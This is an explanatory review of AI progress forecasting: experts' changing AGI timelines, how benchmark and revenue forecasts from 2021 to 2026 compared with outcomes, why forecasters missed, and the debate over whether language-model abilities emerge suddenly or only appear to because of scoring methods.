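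Hinton, who says he was too pessimistic about general intelligence, was too optimistic about radiology. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists in large numbers.

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In July 2023 he told a United States Senate committee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. He wrote that leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and that he now believed it could come within a few years or a couple of decades. His earlier range was wide enough that an arrival around 2040 would fit both views.

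Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind most abruptly. He wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a celebrated book on minds and machines, and had seen no reason in principle why computers could not rival people, but he had considered the goal too remote to worry about. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 was clueless about its own cluelessness, because it confidently answered nonsense questions such as what the world record was for walking across the English Channel. About a year later he said in a podcast interview that his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared AI would leave humanity far behind. He had also been wrong about chess, guessing in 1979 that any program able to beat every human player would have general intelligence and might not want to play.

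These accounts are good evidence that the surprise was real, since two of the three men were admitting errors about their own field. They are weaker evidence of a break in the trend, because none of the three had published a curve that the new models then departed from, and all of them were recalling their earlier beliefs after the event. Researchers had also experienced rapid progress before. In the 2016 survey, 65% said their area had moved faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and the same group put HLMI 45 years away.

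### People who expected fast progress

Other people expected rapid progress and wrote down why. Their work shows that the evidence available before ChatGPT did not require a forecast of human-level AI around 2060.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged. He gave it a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of late dates, whose most likely single year was 2025 and whose average was 2028. If the years run from the end of 2011, the most likely wait is 14 years and the average wait is 17, which is enough to recover the whole curve. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time:

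14 = exp(μ − σ²) and 17 = exp(μ + σ²/2), so σ ≈ 0.36 and exp(μ) ≈ 16 years

Legg's even-odds date was therefore about the end of 2027, and he gave human-level AI only about a 36% chance of existing by the end of 2025. That year ended without general agreement that it existed, which counts only mildly against his forecast. He has said that he first formed the view about a decade before that post, after reading Ray Kurzweil's projections of computing power and data. So he foresaw the approximate timing but did not identify large language models as the technology that would lead to human-level AI.

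In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen argued that GPT-3 had gained new abilities because it was bigger, with hardly any change of design, and that larger networks would gain more. In Gwern's account, once a network has learned grammar and facts, it can only reduce its prediction errors further by learning to follow an argument or understand why a character in a story acts as she does. On this view, reasoning would emerge from prediction if developers kept paying for more compute.

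He also tried a calculation that he himself called irresponsible. A formula fitted to earlier models gave:

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 units of compute, where one unit is 10^15 operations a second for a day, and the model reached a loss of 1.73. If a person's loss were half of that, a model would need about 2.2 million times as much compute to match it. At the fastest recent growth in computing budgets, developers could afford that by about 2027. If budgets stopped growing so quickly but the cost of compute kept falling, it would take until about 2038.

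The forecast got the direction of progress right when many researchers dismissed scaling, but it was wrong to use human loss as the yardstick for human abilities. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues published experiments showing that people are worse than even small language models at guessing the next token, so matching human loss cannot be what gives a model human abilities. Models also became capable of useful reasoning with far less than 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, and much of that ability came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

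Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a much more elaborate forecast in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, one with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and when somebody could afford it. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations (10^15 a second for a billion seconds, or roughly 32 years). Another was all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much data a network of roughly brain-like size would need. She then projected better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets, and estimated an even chance of a transformative model by about 2050.

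In 2022 Cotra moved that date to about 2040, partly because she thought AI able to automate AI research might be enough, and because she had given too little thought to how early models might become useful for programming. Taken at face value, the smallest anchor already looks wrong, since Google's PaLM used more than 10^24 operations in 2022 without transforming the economy. Cotra had given this anchor only about 5% of the weight, partly because existing methods learn less efficiently than children do. The anchors ranged from 10^24 to 10^41 operations, so her answer depended heavily on which ones she trusted.

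Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, made the most detailed prediction. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he posted in August 2021, describes each year from 2022 on. He expected chatbots to become widely popular, training runs to cost hundreds of millions of dollars and developers to get better results by having models work through problems in steps. These predictions were remarkably close, and he made them more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected AI to reach expert level in 2025 at the board game Diplomacy, which requires negotiation in ordinary language, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of regular players in an online league in November 2022. He also expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to help split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, which has not happened to that extent. The scenario ends in 2026 because he found the following year too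 hard to write. He later returned to that year in the scenario *AI 2027*, and other people have begun checking its dates against events.

These four people are well known partly because they were roughly right, so it is easy to be too impressed by them. Early optimists also have a long record of failure. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A fair comparison would include everyone who, in 2020, expected fast progress, but no such list exists. Still, the four show that before 2022 a careful person could extrapolate growth in compute and expect something like the present. Many experts, but not all, failed to anticipate it.

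### What experts expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments) and members of the public several times a year. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. The middle half of the distribution runs from 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance and, on the same condition, expect AGI in 2047.

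Under this demanding definition, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A system that surpassed almost every lawyer, programmer and accountant but struggled with one kind of office work would not qualify. The question also asks when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it does. A footnote in the same report gives a looser description, based on top human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical tasks.

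The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median estimate of that chance was 80%, which implies about a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. Without the assumption, the median date is therefore around 2057, although medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

The AI Impacts respondents of December 2024 had put HLMI in 2042, eight years before the panel's date for AGI, even though HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. The two groups differ, but the earlier date for a harder target is another reason not to take these years too literally. A looser definition makes the date much earlier. A Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 defined AGI only as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as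 a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, yet 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

The panel's views of AI's wider effects have changed less sharply than the survey's forecast dates did in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

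## How did numerical forecasts compare with what happened?

Since 2021, several groups have asked people for probabilities on questions that resolve within a few years, such as the best score on a benchmark by a certain date. Those questions have now resolved, so the forecasts can be checked, whereas a forecast for 2047 can't be yet. Some of the forecasters had money at stake.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

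In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, launched a contest to predict progress on four benchmarks. His group had recently released one of them, MATH, which consists of high-school competition problems without multiple-choice options. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether a system could recognise actions in short videos, and objects in small images altered to fool it. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool per benchmark. They gave a probability distribution for the best score in June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

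Forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model reached about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on videos and somewhat slower on altered images.

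The error in the MATH forecast was partly excusable, because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, and Google announced the record-setting model, Minerva, on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 without that restriction. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, four years after Minerva reached that score. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH too aggressive, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

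Forecasts were better in the second year. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022, with his reasoning. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, at his 66th. Volunteers on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters were within range on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. Their July 2022 median for MMLU was 72.5%, even though combining two existing methods would already have given about 74.2%, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). Two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, but much of the first year's surprise seems to have been avoidable once people had Minerva's result and thought carefully about it.

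In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, performance on benchmarks improved faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of AI papers grew more slowly. Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament, which had 111 questions, 69 of them with clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested the forecasts for bias by checking where each outcome fell in the predicted distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on. Taken together, the outcomes were consistent with that pattern, because the errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

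Prieto doubts that we can learn much about AI from these other measures. The computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the tournament provides little evidence about the models that people now argue about.

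### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes four AI outcomes that went well beyond what most participants expected. Three were scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth came in July 2025, when AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students.

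| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Surprise | Domain experts' probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Average probability | 9.7% | | 24.6% | |

The columns in bits come from a standard way of scoring forecasts:

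surprise = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, so the result carried about 5.4 bits of surprise, slightly more than a coin landing heads five times in a row. An outcome given a 50% chance carries one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. Forecasters minimize their expected surprise by stating their honest probabilities. Even good forecasters sometimes miss badly, because about two out of a hundred unrelated events given a 2.3% chance should happen.

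The superforecasters' column adds up to 15 bits, or odds of about 1 in 32,000, but this sum is valid only for independent outcomes, and these four all depended on how quickly language models improved. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that language models will improve quickly. If they do, each of the four results has an 80% chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 2% chance. Each result then has an overall probability of 9.8%, close to the superforecasters' average. If the results were independent, all four would happen together about once in 10,800 cases. In this example they happen together 4.1% of the time, because rapid improvement makes all four likely at once.

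In the extreme case where gold always comes with the other three results, the four together are only as surprising as the gold medal alone, at 5.4 bits. The superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic about language models, but they may have made one large mistake that affected all four answers.

In their late 2021 argument about takeoff, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. The result was a surprise of 3.6 bits for Christiano and at most 2.6 bits for Yudkowsky, so it favours Yudkowsky's expectations by about two to one. That is modest evidence, and both men had thought the result unlikely.

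The same participants were too optimistic about clean energy, so their errors on AI did not come from a general habit of underestimating technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

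Across all 38 questions, including those unrelated to AI, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat two simple rules: predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat continuing the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Participants' accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no relation to how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100. On a question that resolves in 2030, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by then.

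### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, the group AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to predict the year. They were far more bullish than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The research organisation Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
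|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
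| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven tasks. They were too low on Cybench and OSWorld and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Benchmark progress in 2025 was fast, but its overall pace did not noticeably surprise the forecasters. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

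Survey respondents missed by the most on revenue. The figures are annualised, meaning that a recent month's sales are converted into a yearly rate. The survey's starting value was out of date, since the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct starting value gives $19.2 billion, but actual revenue grew nearly fivefold. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, but a model could also qualify for the "high" rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

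The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also made forecasts for 2026. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, predicted in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. He later reported scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was also well above the panel's average, but the best model had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that level by July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or total economic output yet.

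The panel had more evidence by spring 2026 but was still too cautious. Between 20 April and 11 May, panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a skilled person would need. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened. That was most of the increase that experts had expected by the end of the year.

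Individual forecasters' accuracy also varies by subject. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who built the "biological anchors" forecast and now works at the AI testing organisation METR, predicted what AI would do that year. For each of five areas, she named one task she thought 80% likely and a harder one she thought 20% likely. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judges that AI had reached such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead of her predictions. Several systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, and AI agents had proved or refuted more than a dozen open research questions. Progress in logistics only matched her predictions, and she knew of no AI that had organised a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish.

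Cotra scored her predictions with a lot of help from AI models, and some of her verdicts depend on judgment. She had put a 20% chance on AI writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI had produced the mathematics by August, but readers doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper on its own.

### Forecasts that were too early

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario includes enough dates and quantities to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a review by the same authors, estimates that reality had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

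The average combines quite different errors. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model had reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the leading company's does in the scenario. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

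The estimate that the scenario was a third too fast also depends on how the results are combined. It averages categories such as revenue and computing power. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a median pace of 84%, mainly because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Measured by the length of coding tasks that models could do, progress was at 66% of the pace on the originally published graph, which contained an error, and 104% of the pace on a corrected central path from the same forecasting model.

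*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. Revenue had exceeded even this scenario's figure. Todd points out that the scenario gives the leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Benchmark results may make the scenario look more accurate than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares its projections with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. The scenario's forecasters had expected some gap between benchmark tasks and real ones, but Naam's comparison suggests that a forecast about research should not be judged mainly by test scores.

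The expected dates behind AI 2027 moved later and then earlier again. Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when work on it began. By publication Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and he moved it later still during 2025. Expectations across the field also moved later in the second half of 2025, according to Wiblin (2026). They had moved earlier after the first reasoning models, but ended up later than they had been before those models came out. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took Kokotajlo's change in November 2025 as proof that AGI was not coming in 2027.

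In April 2026 the forecasts shifted back to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to new test results and to faster growth in the length of tasks that models could do.

A much larger revision followed on 10 November, to forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland had previously expected it around 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole team now expects it in 2027 unless companies or governments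 deliberately slow development. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

The team calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The result therefore carried more than 4.6 bits of surprise, nearly as much as Olympiad gold did for the superforecasters. It may also be stronger evidence than the Olympiad result that the trend changed, because these forecasters follow the relevant measurements closely and had built a model that allows for AI speeding up research.

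However, their surprise depends on an estimate that outsiders cannot fully check. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Some well-informed people were also less surprised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. He thinks people who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

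*2025 in AI predictions* includes simpler predictions by other people that failed. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by 2025. A poster, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions with million-dollar rewards, by the end of that year. McLau's forecast was wrong but much closer than most, since OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one. Mathematicians have not finished checking that solution.

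Forecasters on Metaculus have long predicted when a single system will be "weakly general", which requires passing a version of the Turing test, doing well on a school mathematics exam and on language puzzles, and learning an old Atari game. In 2023 their median date fell to around 2026, but it has since moved later even as models kept improving. This may be partly because developers have little commercial reason to prepare one system for all four tests.

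### Why the forecasts missed

A common explanation is that forecasters did not extrapolate trends, and it fits several of the misses. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons for their low Cybench forecasts and found that many had said the tasks were hard without projecting the scores. Some also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

The expert panel's time-horizon forecast had the same problem. It rose from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, which means doubling about every seven months. Only weeks earlier, Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated a doubling time of four to four and a half months. At four months, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by December. Todd, who predicted 6 hours, gave more weight to the recent trend. His earlier forecasts had been too low because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last and often picked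 a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one.

How people extrapolate matters as well. Early scores on a hard benchmark often grow by a roughly constant percentage, so a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Todd admits that he had not fully appreciated this. Near the top, scores slow down because they cannot pass 100%. Forecasters can allow for both effects by using log-odds:

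log-odds = ln[score / (1 − score)]

In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters expected scores on MATH to rise by 5.8 percentage points, but they rose by 43.4, about seven times as much. Even in log-odds, which is a better scale, the rise was about four times what they expected (2.61 instead of 0.67). They also had hardly any trend to follow, because researchers had tested very few models on MATH by then. A careful forecaster could have given a wider range, but not a central estimate near 50%.

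Extrapolation also fails when growth speeds up. Respondents who expected revenue to keep growing as it had in earlier years made forecasts for 2025 that were too low.

Another explanation is that forecasters underestimated how much companies would spend on AI. This accounts fairly well for the MMLU results. Steinhardt found that the gains up to 2023 came mainly from building larger models, and he had forgotten that developers would also train them on more data. It accounts less well for the MATH results, where fine-tuning on worked solutions seems to have contributed a lot. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasters overestimated growth in computing power, although much of that computing power had little to do with AI. The *AI 2027* team thinks that no company had run a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's by the end of 2025, yet models improved considerably that year. Forecasters clearly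 underestimated revenue, which pays for future investment, but higher revenue than expected cannot by itself explain a benchmark score in the same year.

People also looked for the error inside compute-based forecasts such as Cotra's. These had no term for AI speeding up its own development, but that omission cannot be the main reason they ran late. When Tom Davidson added such a term in 2023, the median date moved only from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thinks even 2043 now looks late and that this feedback has barely begun to have an effect.

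The explanation that fits the widest range of errors is that people misjudged which tasks are hard for AI. Forecasters were far too pessimistic about competition mathematics, which very few people can do well, and too optimistic about simple tasks in messy settings. The pattern includes the altered images in Steinhardt's contest, the robots in the AI Impacts surveys and probably the children's parties and weddings on Cotra's list. It also fits training methods that rely on automatic checking, since a program cannot easily check whether the arrangements for a wedding will work.

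Todd made this mistake even after most of these results were known. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. SWE-bench Verified is an exception, because forecasters expected higher scores than models achieved, even though a program can check the answers and companies trained models heavily for it.

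The idea also predates these forecasts. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Forecasters in 2022 could have used his observation to work out which errors to watch for, but not to predict that AI would win Olympiad gold three years later.

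## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether large language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. If every small model fails at a task and a large one then succeeds, the earlier scores show no trend to extrapolate, so even a careful forecaster will be surprised.

### The evidence for sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The paper plots test scores against training compute for five families of models. On the tasks it calls emergent, scores stay at about the level of random guessing and then rise sharply as compute increases.

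One plot covers adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 scored close to zero at its smaller sizes and did clearly better at 13 billion parameters, a size that took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. Google's LaMDA models did not clearly improve until about 10^23 operations. For three-digit addition alone, Krakauer and colleagues give accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

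Another plot shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark covering 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average across the subjects, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 operations did much better.

The scale at which an ability first appeared varied enormously:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
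|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving mathematical word problems in written steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Answering MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

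Compute rises about 28,000-fold from the first row to the last. The scale at which an ability appears also depends on the model. Chinchilla, trained on much more text than GPT-3, beat guessing on 30 of the MMLU subjects with only 70 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower some of these figures, and they do not claim that any ability requires a particular scale.

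The last row shows the risk of inferring too much from a failure. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test, its developers suspected its design, which reads text only from left to right. They suggested building a similarly large model that reads in both directions. Google later succeeded with PaLM, which kept the left-to-right design but was larger.

The plots contain few points, however. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the plots would look the same whether ability rose steadily over that range or jumped somewhere within it.

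### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation in 2023. They argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, the model has to get all of them right, and errors at different steps are independent:

chance of a fully correct answer = (chance of getting each step right)^10

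| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

As models grow, researchers who give credit for each correct step see steady improvement, while those who accept only perfect answers see almost complete failure and then fairly sudden success.

The same argument applies to tokens. If a model's average loss on each token of an answer is ℓ, the chance of getting all n tokens right is roughly exp(−nℓ). The loss can therefore fall smoothly, as scaling laws predict, while accuracy on long answers climbs steeply. This approximation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true, but it gives curves of about the right shape.

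Short tests exaggerate how suddenly abilities appear. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on about nine out of ten 100-question tests and appear unable to do the task at all.

Multiple-choice questions have a cut-off too. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 32% gets no marks, but a slightly larger model that reverses those figures gets full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark reports how often an underlying continuous score exceeds a fixed level. It adds that averaging results from easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold.

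The choice of scoring can change whether GPT-3's progress at addition seems to speed up or slow down as the model grows. If the model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right independently, whole-answer accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. Each doubling of the model's size added about 6 percentage points to whole-answer accuracy up to 13 billion parameters and about 19 points after that, while the gain in per-digit accuracy fell from about 19 points per doubling to 13.

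Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the answers were four or five digits long, accuracy jumped as the models grew. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn a model's answer into the right one, and the improvement became smooth. When they used many more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

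The researchers next looked at BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. Of its 39 preferred scoring methods, only four had produced any of the emergent abilities on a hand-made list, and two of those four accounted for more than 92% of the abilities. One gives a mark only if the answer matches the expected text exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. Both are very common ways to score a language model, so their large share is less decisive than it looks. In a more direct test, the researchers rescored Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

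A few jumps can also appear by chance when researchers have many results to search. About 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and ten model families make some 88,000 combinations.

Finally, the team created jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with error below a chosen limit, the networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct them suddenly. Requiring a network to identify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake had a similar effect.

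These experiments prove that a scoring method can create a jump, but not that it created every jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't rule out emergent abilities in large models. Wei and colleagues had also noticed the scoring problem. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were near chance. They thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred in tasks where the model only has to choose between options. Schaeffer's point about cut-offs in multiple-choice questions partly answers that objection.

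Strict scoring may still be the best guide to when a model becomes worth using, since an accountant can't use a total with only most of its digits right. But it doesn't reliably show whether anything changed abruptly inside the model.

### Jumps that survive other ways of scoring

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss instead of size. The researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on. A small model could therefore match a larger one if it trained for long enough.

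On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, models stayed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

Du and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had created this threshold by rescoring the two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score did start to improve earlier, but that improvement is misleading. For one question the score is:

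Brier score = sum over all options of (probability given to the option − 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong)²

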